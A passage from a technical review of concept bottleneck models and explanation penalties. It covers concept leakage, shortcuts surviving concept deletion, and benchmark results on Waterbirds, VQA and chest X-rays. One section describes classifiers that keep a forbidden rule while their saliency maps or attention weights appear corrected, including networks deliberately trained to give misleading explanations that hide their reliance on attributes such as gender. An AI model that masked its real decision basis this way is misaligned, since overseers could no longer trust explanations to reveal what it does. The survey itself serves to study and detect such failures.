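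Scaling up works better in this example because it needs no training data, so it cannot introduce a new shortcut. But this depends on "reeds" having no weight to begin with. LaBo gives every concept a positive weight, so scaling up the rest would also increase the weight on "reeds".

Deleting both scenery concepts solves the problem here, but the scores then explain only 36% of the variation in the training labels, compared with 83% originally. As with the asthma column, cross-validation would therefore favour keeping "reeds".

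*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) derives an approximation to the model that results from removing concepts and refitting. A good approximation would also reproduce the shift to "reeds".

### Scores that carry more than their names

Deleting all the scenery concepts works only if the "webbed feet" score doesn't also depend on the scenery. If that score rose by 0.3 for every unit of water and had a weight of 0.60, each unit of water would still raise the output by 0.18.

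*Leakage* is information in a concept score about something other than the named concept. Mahinpei et al. and Margeloiu et al. reported in 2021 that concept scores can help predict the label even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. Leakage can occur through small differences in a score. For example, scores of 0.71 and 0.69 may both mean "probably webbed feet", but the last layer can use the difference if one score is more common for birds on water.

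Hard concept bottleneck models, which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, round each concept score to yes or no before the last layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. Rounding removes small differences, but not errors large enough to change the rounded score. If a lake makes the network predict "webbed feet", the rounded score still carries information about the lake.

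Leakage can make corrections ineffective. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that standard bottleneck models classified the images in one dataset accurately, but that correcting their concept scores by hand did little to improve their predictions. The paper attributes this to severe leakage.

The way researchers label concepts can also add information about the class. ChatGPT lists concepts separately for positive and negative reviews, and Sun and colleagues set a concept's training score to zero for every review of the other class. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%. But a positive review that mentions high prices gets a score of zero for "overpriced", so the concept layer learns a score that depends partly on overall sentiment. The scores for all the other negative concepts are trained on the same kind of labels, so they still carry information about sentiment after someone deletes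 "overpriced".

VLG-CBM has a similar weakness. Srivastava and colleagues give the detector only the concepts listed for the image's own class. If "water" is on the list for ducks but not for sparrows, a sparrow beside a lake gets the label "no water".

### Right word, wrong part of the picture

A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. For example, CLIP's score for "webbed feet" can rise because of the water around the bird. Label-free models learn to reproduce these scores, and LaBo uses them directly.

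Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each concept. Averaged over the 11 datasets, annotators judged that the concept applied to only 14.1% of the images. Very small images in two of the datasets may partly explain this. Choosing concepts at random from GPT-3's suggestions raised the figure to 22.5%, so LaBo's preference for distinctive phrases seems to select concepts that CLIP recognises less well.

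Checking each concept against a detector should help. On CUB, where people have labelled the concepts in each image, Grounding DINO found 97% of the concepts present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. Srivastava and colleagues also train on crops around the detected boxes, which show a concept with less of its surroundings.

However, the detector checks the labels used in training, not the evidence used by the trained concept layer, which takes features of the whole image as input. On the original bird photographs, VLG-CBM scored 75.79% and an ordinary network scored 76.70%. On Waterbirds, which has different backgrounds, both scored 69.83%. The bottleneck made the predictions easier to interpret but barely changed how much accuracy fell on new backgrounds.

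### Random concepts

Meaningless concepts can also give high accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues explain why with a theorem about a concept layer whose weights are random numbers. Suppose the network produces $d$ features, the concept layer turns them into $k$ scores, and an ordinary linear classifier on the features has weights $w$. The average squared error of the best imitation of that classifier using only the random scores is at most

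$$E(k) \leq \lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \geq d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on how widely the features vary. With at least as many random scores as features, it is almost always possible to solve for the original features, so the bottleneck loses nothing.

Deleting a concept may not remove the information its score carried. The label-free ImageNet model calculates 4,505 concept scores from 2,048 features. If the scores are varied enough, those left after any one deletion still determine all the features. Refitting the last layer could then recover the old classifier exactly if the layer were not required to be sparse.

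Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class. The table gives accuracy with a limit of five.

| Dataset and underlying network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet, trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
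| CUB, trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

With CLIP, the limit clearly separates random concepts from those of VLG-CBM. It works less well when the network has already learned the bird species. Five random concepts per class then reach 68.91% accuracy, more than the label-free concepts, probably because the features already separate the species so well that almost any combination of them is informative.

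The limit also makes the model easier to inspect. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained without the limit and kept only the five largest weights per class, which changed 49% of the label-free model's decisions and 81% of LaBo's. A person who reads only the top concepts of such a model can therefore miss much of what determines its output. But a limit of five doesn't stop "reeds" from replacing "water" after a refit.

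LaBo's results support the same warning, but less strongly. With all the training data, concepts chosen at random from GPT-3's suggestions for each class gave 85.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the concepts LaBo selected. The random concepts were still about the right classes, so the result shows that careful selection adds little when data are plentiful, not that the words don't matter.

### A second route around the concepts

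A short list of concepts often misses something useful, so some models add a *residual connection*, which predicts the label directly from the network's features $a(x)$:

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x) + r\big(a(x)\big)$$

The residual connection raised the accuracy of the post-hoc models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 52.0% to 68.0%. But deleting "dog" from the concept scores does not remove information about dogs from $a(x)$. In the MetaShift experiments, the residual connection reduced the gain from deletion and scaling from 9.3 points to 5.8.

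In the user study, however, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 points without the residual connection and 9.4 with it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the concept weights first and the residual part afterwards, so the residual part may gain little accuracy by learning a shortcut that the concepts already capture. It would gain more if it were retrained after the deletion. On ordinary test images, they also found that the residual part mostly changed predictions that the concept layer had made with low confidence, and that these changes corrected mistakes. They did not measure this on images without the shortcut.

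Sun and colleagues needed a similar bypass to generate text, because a few concepts cannot determine every next word. They trained it against a linear classifier that predicted the concept from the bypass, so that the bypass would lose this information. They then raised the score for one topic and checked whether the generated text was about it. On news topics, this succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the adversarial training. The bypass could still carry the concept in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

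### Measuring leakage

Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, so several recent papers propose ways to measure it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a "young" score that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male. The paper's measure adds concepts one at a time, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the label, and checks at each step whether the learned scores predict the label better than the true values do. The result is 0 if they never do and close to 1 if leakage is severe.

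*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information concept representations carry beyond the concepts themselves. The tests mostly used synthetic data, and the stability of the estimate depended on the classifier used.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs. Concept-task leakage is the information a predicted concept carries about the label beyond what the concept's true value carries. Interconcept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other.

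| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

CEM represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, such vectors tend to increase leakage. The figures come from one training run per design, so small differences may be due to chance.

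The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores can therefore be free of leakage and still have little effect on its decisions, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the label depends on the concepts.

Concept-task leakage can also miss the error that matters most for a shortcut, a concept score that responds to the wrong feature, because it compares amounts of information and not their sources. Suppose webbed feet identify waterbirds perfectly and the two classes are equally common. The true concept then carries 1 bit of information about the label. If the "webbed feet" score instead follows the water, which matches the bird in 95% of images, it carries only about 0.71 bits. Since this is less than 1 bit, the measure finds no leakage.

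### What deletion guarantees

In a bottleneck without a residual connection, the effect of replacing background $g$ with $g'$ behind the same bird $b$ is

$$f(b, g') - f(b, g) = \sum_j w_j\big[s_j(b, g') - s_j(b, g)\big]$$

Deleting "water" removes its term from this sum for every image, no matter how much the score changes. A gradient penalty does not guarantee this. However, deletion only stops background pixels from affecting the output through the "water" score, while a penalty on those pixels applies to every way they can affect the output.

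A penalty along a concept direction also reaches further than deletion. In a post-hoc model whose concept vectors $c_j$ have length 1, moving the activation by a distance $\epsilon$ along the vector for "water" changes the output by

$$\epsilon \sum_j w_j\,(c_j \cdot c_{\text{water}})$$

Deletion removes only the term for "water". If the vectors for "reeds" and "water" have a cosine of 0.5 and "reeds" has a weight of 0.57, the output still changes by about 0.28 for each unit of movement along the "water" vector. The penalty from Dreyer and colleagues would push the whole sum towards zero, but only approximately.

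Even when deletion fails, the bottleneck makes the failure easier to trace. A person can paste a few birds onto two backgrounds each, see which remaining scores change, and multiply each change by its weight to find how much it shifts the prediction. If "reeds" or "webbed feet" accounts for the shift, the person knows which score to delete or retrain next.

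## How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep its rule

A network without a concept bottleneck has no list of named weights to check, so better explanations are often the main sign that a penalty has worked. The case for the penalty depends on explanations describing the model's behaviour faithfully. But training can lower the penalty by changing only the quantity that the explanation measures, without changing the predictions.

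### Moving the evidence to the other class

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax turns the logits $f_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{h(x)}$, so no probability changes, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla h(x)$. Since $h$ can be any function of the input, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that the gradient of a single logit may carry no information about how a classifier tells classes apart.

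For example, let $x_1$ describe the bird and $x_2$ the background, with $x_2$ positive for water and negative for land. Each logit in the second row of the table equals the corresponding logit in the first row minus $2\max(x_2, 0)$.

| | Waterbird logit | Landbird logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $x_1 + 2x_2$ | $0$ | $x_1 + 2x_2$ |
| Shifted | $x_1 - 2\max(-x_2, 0)$ | $-2\max(x_2, 0)$ | $x_1 + 2x_2$ |

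In Waterbirds-100%, every waterbird in the training set is on water, where the shifted waterbird logit is $x_1$. Every landbird is on land, where the shifted landbird logit is 0. The correct class's logit therefore has zero slope with respect to the background on every training image, so a penalty on that slope is zero. But a waterbird on land with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ still gets a waterbird probability of only 27%. The shifted network treats water as evidence against landbirds instead of evidence for waterbirds, which isn't especially contrived.

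Penalties on log-probabilities are immune to this shift. Since

$$\log p_k = f_k - \log \sum_j e^{f_j},$$

adding $h(x)$ to every logit adds it to both terms on the right, and it cancels. The loss from Ross and colleagues uses log-probabilities, so it gives the two networks in the table the same penalty.

It is less clear whether GALS is immune. Petryk and colleagues penalise $dy/dx$, which they describe only as the gradient of the output $y$, and their formula also uses $y$ for the label. The shift has no effect on the penalty if the output is a probability or log-probability, but the shifted network can satisfy the penalty if the output is a logit.

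Class activation maps have the same weakness, because they use the weights behind a single logit. Adding the same number to a feature map's weight for every class changes every class activation map but none of the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar problem with Grad-CAM on a VGG network. After the network was altered in a way that left its probabilities unchanged, Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed after the softmax did not change. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before computing the map fixes this simply, because it removes any shift that all classes share.

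Some attributions also depend on how the pixels are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that compute the same function, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their input gradients are identical, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives different maps. In the first encoding, a black pixel has the value 0, so this attribution is zero however strongly the classifier responds to the pixel. In the second, a black pixel has the value −1, so the attribution is nonzero whenever the gradient is, and a penalty can reduce it.

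### A steep step between the data points

Log-probabilities don't help if the output is flat at every training image and changes somewhere in between. Suppose that a background feature $x$ is 0 in all landbird images and 1 in all waterbird images, and that the logit for "waterbird" (with the other logit fixed at 0) is

$$f(x) = 10\tanh\big(50(x - 0.5)\big)$$

The logit is about −10 at $x = 0$ and 10 at $x = 1$, so the background completely determines the answer. The slope is

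$$f'(x) = \frac{500}{\cosh^2\big(50(x - 0.5)\big)}$$

which is 500 in the middle but only about $4 \times 10^{-19}$ at either data point. Even with a weight of 1,000, the squared log-probability penalty is around $10^{-34}$ per image. Almost 99% of the change in the output happens between $x = 0.45$ and $x = 0.55$, where there are no images.

Ordinary training could move towards such a rule. The table replaces the 50 in the formula with a steepness $k$.

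| Steepness $k$ | Logit at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 10.0 | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ |

Once $k$ is above about 1.5, a steeper step reduces the slope at the data and makes the model more confident in the correct answers, so it lowers both the explanation penalty and the cross-entropy. Only weight decay penalises a steeper step, because a steep step needs large weights.

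In this example, the decision boundary is at $x = 0.5$, where no training image could constrain it, although Ross and colleagues call input gradients "exactly what is required for constraining the decision boundary".

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, observed a milder version of the problem in a toy example, where it arose from training rather than by design. They fitted a three-layer network to points with two features and penalised the slope of its output with respect to the second. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved elsewhere, so the second feature still affected the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

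The output can even be flat at every possible image. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to a loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. The same idea can hide reliance on a pixel. Digital images usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, which become $0, 1/255, 2/255, \dots, 1$ after scaling. Let the difference between two logits be

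$$d(x) = 2x - \frac{2}{m}\sin(mx), \qquad m = 510\pi$$

At each of the 256 levels, $d(x)$ is exactly $2x$ and its slope is exactly zero, yet changing the pixel from black to white changes the output by 2. Zero gradients on all real inputs therefore would not prove that a model ignores a feature, unless there is also some limit on how sharply the function can bend. A network is unlikely to learn 255 tiny ripples by accident, however, and resizing an image would produce values between the levels.

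Attributions computed along a path can detect the hidden change. Integrated gradients from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ give the step function an attribution of 20, which is the full change in its output.

### Networks trained to mislead

Several groups have deliberately trained networks to give false explanations. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned image classifiers with an extra loss term on their saliency maps. The maps then highlighted regions the researchers had chosen, on new images as well as training images, and the classifiers stayed almost as accurate. A constraint on explanations can therefore generalise to new data without making the explanations more truthful.

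In 2020, Dimanov and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty on the gradient with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as gender. Several explanation methods then ranked the attribute as unimportant, but the classifiers could remain unfair. This penalty is very similar to the one from Ross and colleagues, so the optimiser receives the same kind of signal even though the purpose differs.

Anders and colleagues explained in the same year why so many such changes are possible. Real images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. If two neighbouring lake pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, adding $c(x_1 - x_2)$ to the output changes nothing on real images, but it changes the gradient by $c$ at $x_1$ and by $-c$ at $x_2$. So if a mask covers only $x_1$, a model can change its output from $2x_1$ to $2x_2$ and avoid the penalty, much as the weight on asthma moved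 to the inhaler column. Anders and colleagues suggested keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary.

Attention weights are just as easy to manipulate. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) penalised models for attending to words they were not supposed to use, such as gendered words when predicting someone's occupation. The attention on these words almost disappeared, but the models continued to use them. In a user study, the altered attention weights misled people about whether the model relied on gender.

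These experiments prove that accurate networks with misleading explanations exist and that standard training methods can find them. A corrected explanation therefore doesn't guarantee a corrected rule. The experiments don't show how often a well-intentioned penalty leaves the old rule in place. Someone who wants to deceive can choose the loss, the starting network and the stopping point so that the old behaviour survives. In ordinary use, the outcome depends on whether hiding the shortcut is easier than learning the core feature. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty did more than hide the shortcut, because it restored accuracy on images with random grey patches.

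The labels can still reward a hidden shortcut unintentionally. In Waterbirds-100%, using the background never causes a training error, so cross-entropy does not push the model to stop using it. *Taking a HINT*, the source of the HINT ranking loss, reports a failure of this kind in models that combine images and text. Earlier work had trained such models to attend to the regions that people considered important. Their attention maps became more like human ones, but the training did not reduce their reliance on language instead of the image. The attention weights feed a later classifier, which can make predictions without relying on the regions they select.

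### When a constraint comes with a guarantee

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* studies when a constraint on explanations helps a model learn. It defines an explanation as any quantity computed from a model and an input, and a constraint as a set of allowed values for that quantity. An explanation loss measures how far the model's explanations are from the allowed values. People can check the constraint only on a sample of inputs, so the paper analyzes how well a model will satisfy it on average over new inputs from the same source.

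Suppose there are $n$ labelled examples and $k$ examples with explanations. Let $H_\tau$ be the set of models whose average explanation loss is at most $\tau$. If $h$ has the lowest training error among the models that meet the constraint on the sample, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \leq \mathrm{err}(h^*) + 2R_n(H_{\tau+\varepsilon}) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

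Here $h^*$ is the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint, with $\tau - \varepsilon$ in place of $\tau$. $R_n$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the limited number of explanations, and one of its terms is $\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/2k}$. If the explanation loss lies between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, that term is 0.21 for 48 annotated images and 0.02 for 4,795.

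A constraint helps by shrinking the set of allowed models, which lowers the second term and reduces the number of labels needed. It hurts if it excludes all the accurate models, which raises the first term. The theorem doesn't require perfect explanations, so this trade-off also applies to inaccurate masks.

The bound is limited when there are shortcuts, because both the error and the explanation loss are averages over the distribution that produced the training data. For Waterbirds-100%, the theorem therefore applies to new images in which bird and background still match, and a classifier that uses only the background makes no errors on those. The step function also satisfies the gradient constraint almost perfectly on average, because all the data are at $x = 0$ or $x = 1$.

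A theorem in the paper about two-layer networks shows what stronger assumptions can achieve. The network has $m$ hidden units with ReLU activations, so its gradient is constant within regions separated by flat boundaries. The theorem requires the gradient to stay within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere, and it assumes that every region contains some of the data distribution. If $C$ is a bound on the typical size of the inputs, then

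$$R_n \leq \frac{3\tau m C}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad R_n \leq \frac{2BC}{\sqrt{n}}$$

without the constraint, where $B$ limits the total weight on the hidden units. The constraint improves the bound when $\tau < 2B/3m$.

The proof relies on the assumption that every region contains data. Each hidden unit must either bend at the same place as a unit in the reference network, with a similar weight, or have a small weight. A steep step in an empty region would violate this. Gaussian data meet the assumption, but photographs in which bird and background always match don't. The constraint also specifies the whole gradient, while a mask specifies only that part of it should be zero.

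The experiments in the paper likewise tested for more efficient learning, with training and test data from the same distribution. In one, two-layer networks learned to imitate a target network from labelled examples, 1,000 unlabelled inputs and the target's exact gradients at 20 inputs. A simple gradient penalty, similar to the one from Ross and colleagues but without weight decay, did not enforce the constraint well on new inputs. The paper's own method did better. It alternates between two steps:

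1. Find a teacher model that satisfies the constraint and gives predictions close to the current model's on unlabelled data.
2. Train the next model on the labels and the teacher's predictions.

The method also improved accuracy in most settings on two text datasets, YouTube comments and Yelp reviews. On these datasets, the explanations were approximate gradients of simple rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. The method helped most when labels were scarce.

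*Learning with Explanation Constraints* summarises a more general negative result from Bilodeau and colleagues, that common attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave on changed inputs, unless one makes further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm. The smoothness in the toy experiment and the full coverage in the two-layer theorem are such assumptions.

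### Changing the irrelevant pixels during training

Heo and colleagues propose training on changed inputs, as Teso and Kersting did with their counterexamples. If a mask $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels of an image $x$ with label $y$, the model should still classify the image correctly after a change $\epsilon$ to those pixels. Their loss for each image is

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \leq \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big)$$

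where $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second term. The difficulty is finding the worst change, and Heo and colleagues consider three approximations. The last column shows how each would handle the step function at $x = 1$.

| Method | Approximation | Effect on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Avg-Ex | averages the loss over random noise | noise with standard deviation 0.25 crosses the step in 2.3% of draws |
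| PGD-Ex | follows the gradient towards a higher loss | the computed gradient rounds to zero, so the search stays still unless it starts elsewhere |
| IBP-Ex | bounds the output over a whole range of pixel values | detects the step if $\kappa$ is clearly above 0.5 |

IBP-Ex uses *interval bound propagation*, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer to compute a range certain to contain the output. It gives the strongest guarantee, but Heo and colleagues recommend it only for small networks because it scales poorly. In their toy experiment, it produced a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay. For any of the three methods, $\kappa$ or the noise must be large enough to cover realistic differences between backgrounds. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, which applies the gradient penalty to slightly altered copies of each image, has a similar limit.

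Heo and colleagues support their argument with two theorems about *Gaussian process regression*, a method that averages over many smooth functions. There are two features, and the second is the shortcut. A parameter $r$ describes how quickly the functions can vary, with small values for very smooth ones. If the slope in the second feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature by $\delta$ still changes the output by at least

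$$2\delta r\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means growth at the same rate as the expression in brackets. Making this small everywhere requires a small $r$, which means smoothing the whole function, including its response to the core feature. With robust training, the change is at most

$$2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the largest possible change in the feature and the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any input to one on which the model has a low loss. Effective robust training makes $C$ small, so the function doesn't have to be so smooth.

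The second theorem doesn't guarantee that training will achieve a small $C$, and both theorems cover regression with two features, not deep networks. They do show that a gradient penalty needs smoothness between the training points and that robust training needs perturbations that reach most of the relevant inputs.

Reaching them becomes harder as the number of irrelevant pixels grows. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts $y$ from $D$ irrelevant features, each exactly equal to $y$, and one core feature equal to $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. When Avg-Ex adds independent noise to the irrelevant features, the weight on the core feature is

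$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{K + D}$$

With $K = 10$, this weight falls quickly. In the last column, the noise has variance 1 and adds the same random amount to all the irrelevant features at once.

| Irrelevant features $D$ | Core weight, independent noise | Core weight, shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Independent noise largely cancels when the model averages over many features. A lake with random specks still looks like a lake, so a classifier can learn to ignore the specks and keep using the water. Shared noise changes the average, so the model has to rely on the core feature.

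Because the two approaches fail for different reasons, Heo and colleagues combine perturbations with the gradient penalty. They report that this reduced the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method on four datasets, one synthetic and three real. The combination helped most when images had many irrelevant pixels, as in their version of Decoy MNIST.

Pasting a bird onto a different background changes all the irrelevant pixels together, as the shared noise does. But it requires a mask accurate enough to cut out the bird, and someone has to choose realistic new backgrounds. Ross and colleagues preferred gradients partly because they didn't want to define suitable changes for every kind of data.

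## What experiments show about the decision rule

A better saliency map can't show whether training removed a shortcut or only hid it, so the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. A convincing test of an explanation penalty has three parts:

1. The test inputs pair the shortcut with the label in new ways, such as waterbirds on land. Ideally, the same bird appears on both backgrounds.
2. The researchers repeat the training with random or wrong masks and tune it just as carefully. If accuracy rises as much, the content of the masks didn't cause the gain.
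3. If the researchers claim better explanations, they measure them with a method that the training didn't constrain.

Training with correct masks should outperform both training with random masks and ordinary training. Random masks can hurt performance by covering the object, so outperforming them alone is weak evidence that correct masks help.

### Question answering with random regions

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. It can often guess the answer from the question alone, because some answers are common for certain types of question. In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, each type of question has a different mix of answers in the training and test sets, so such guessing is penalised.

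In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two methods that had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. HINT trains the model to rank image regions by importance as people do. Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, and also if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more. HINT took its region scores from human attention maps, and SCR took them from written explanations.

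Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with random scores and with reversed scores, which mark the irrelevant regions as important. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Region scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

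The versions of each method did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the human scores did affect which questions HINT got right. Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. The reversed and random versions of HINT agreed with one another on 94% to 97% of questions, but with the human version on only 90% to 92%.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the methods work by making the model forget which answers are common. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On VQAv2, where the mix of answers stays the same, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test the idea, the researchers replaced the region scores with a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, right or wrong:

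$$L = \mathrm{BCE}\big(P(A), A_{gt}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(P(A), \mathbf{0}\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $P(A)$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers, and $A_{gt}$ contains the correct answers. With $\lambda = 1$, using this loss on a fixed 1% of the training set gave 48.9% accuracy. It isn't obvious why this helps, because a model that minimised the loss exactly on all the data would halve every score and keep the same top answer. The gain presumably comes from how training disturbs the model before it reaches that point.

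The human scores improved the explanations somewhat. HINT and SCR pointed to relevant regions more often with human scores than with the other scores, but the most influential region was still among the three most relevant for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

This is strong evidence that a gain on shifted test data does not prove that a model uses better evidence. But the shortcut here is in the question, while the penalty acts on the image, so the region scores never identify what the model should ignore. The result may not carry over to Waterbirds, where the mask covers the shortcut itself.

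The image data may also have hidden some of the benefit. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these models use automatically extracted image features, which often omit the object the question is about. Training a model to rely on that object can't help when it is missing. After correcting for this in training and testing, they found that visual grounding methods can be much more effective.

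### Human regions that beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, obtained gains that disappeared with random regions. Their method, VisFIS, adds four terms to the usual classification loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly when it receives only the important regions.
- **Uncertainty:** it should spread its probability evenly over the answers when it receives only the unimportant regions.
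- **Invariance:** its attributions for unimportant regions should be zero, as in the penalty from Ross and colleagues.
- **Alignment:** its attributions should resemble the human importance scores.

The sufficiency and uncertainty terms constrain the model's outputs directly, so better-looking attributions can't satisfy them. The table gives accuracy on test questions with a changed mix of answers. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks, and the other two datasets contain photographs.

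| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS, correct regions | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS with correct regions beat both controls on every dataset. With random regions it did worse than training on labels alone, so the added terms helped only when the regions were correct. With LXMERT, a stronger model, the gain over ordinary training on CLEVR-XAI was only about one point.

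On CLEVR-XAI, the alignment term alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points over ordinary training, and the sufficiency term raised it by 4.1. The invariance term raised it by 2.1, slightly less than hiding random regions during training (2.3), which needs no human input. This result gives weak support for using a penalty on irrelevant regions by itself.

Ying and colleagues also asked when better explanations go with correct answers. They call an explanation *plausible* if it ranks regions as people do, and *faithful* if the regions it marks as important drive the prediction. To measure faithfulness, they kept or removed those regions and recorded how much the model's confidence changed.

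Across the CLEVR-XAI models, average plausibility was weakly correlated with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19). In about four million individual predictions, plausibility was correlated with accuracy when the explanation was faithful, but hardly at all when it was unfaithful. Among highly faithful explanations, the most plausible accompanied correct answers about 90% of the time, and the least plausible about 12.5%.

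This fits the idea that a model answers correctly when it really uses the regions people would use. But it is a correlation, and an easy question could produce both a good explanation and a correct answer. VisFIS had less plausible explanations than the ordinary model, with a rank correlation with human scores of 0.23 compared with 0.29. Choosing the model with the most plausible explanations would have meant choosing the one trained with alignment alone, which reached 0.37 but was about two points less accurate than VisFIS on the shifted questions.

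Ying and colleagues then tested whether measurements on ordinary test data could predict accuracy on shifted data. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy. Adding measures of plausibility and faithfulness gave 0.861, and adding measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance gave 0.852. Ordinary accuracy would be much less useful in Waterbirds-100%, where either rule fits the matched images. But that wouldn't make the other measures better predictors, and the result gives little reason to trust them where no shifted data exist.

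Studies of text classifiers suggest the same. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) trained sentiment classifiers on sentences with marked rationales and tested them on reviews from four other sources. None of its measurements on the original kind of text correlated with accuracy on those reviews. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites another 2025 finding that training with human rationales doesn't necessarily help on text from a new source.

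### Chest X-rays with a reversed correlation

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the link between saliency maps and accuracy on medical images. In one experiment, a network had to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, while most of those in the validation and test sets came from the other.

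The researchers compared several ways of using boxes that radiologists had drawn around the pneumonia. GradMask penalises gradients outside the box, using the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff penalises changes in the network's internal activations when someone shuffles the pixels outside the box:

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $L_{\text{clf}}$ is the classification loss, $o(x)$ contains the activations for the original image, and $x_{\text{masked}}$ is the shuffled version. ActDiff therefore constrains how the network responds to a large change in the background, without using an explanation. With a similar aim, the adversarial method trains the network so that a second network can't predict from the activations whether the pixels were shuffled.

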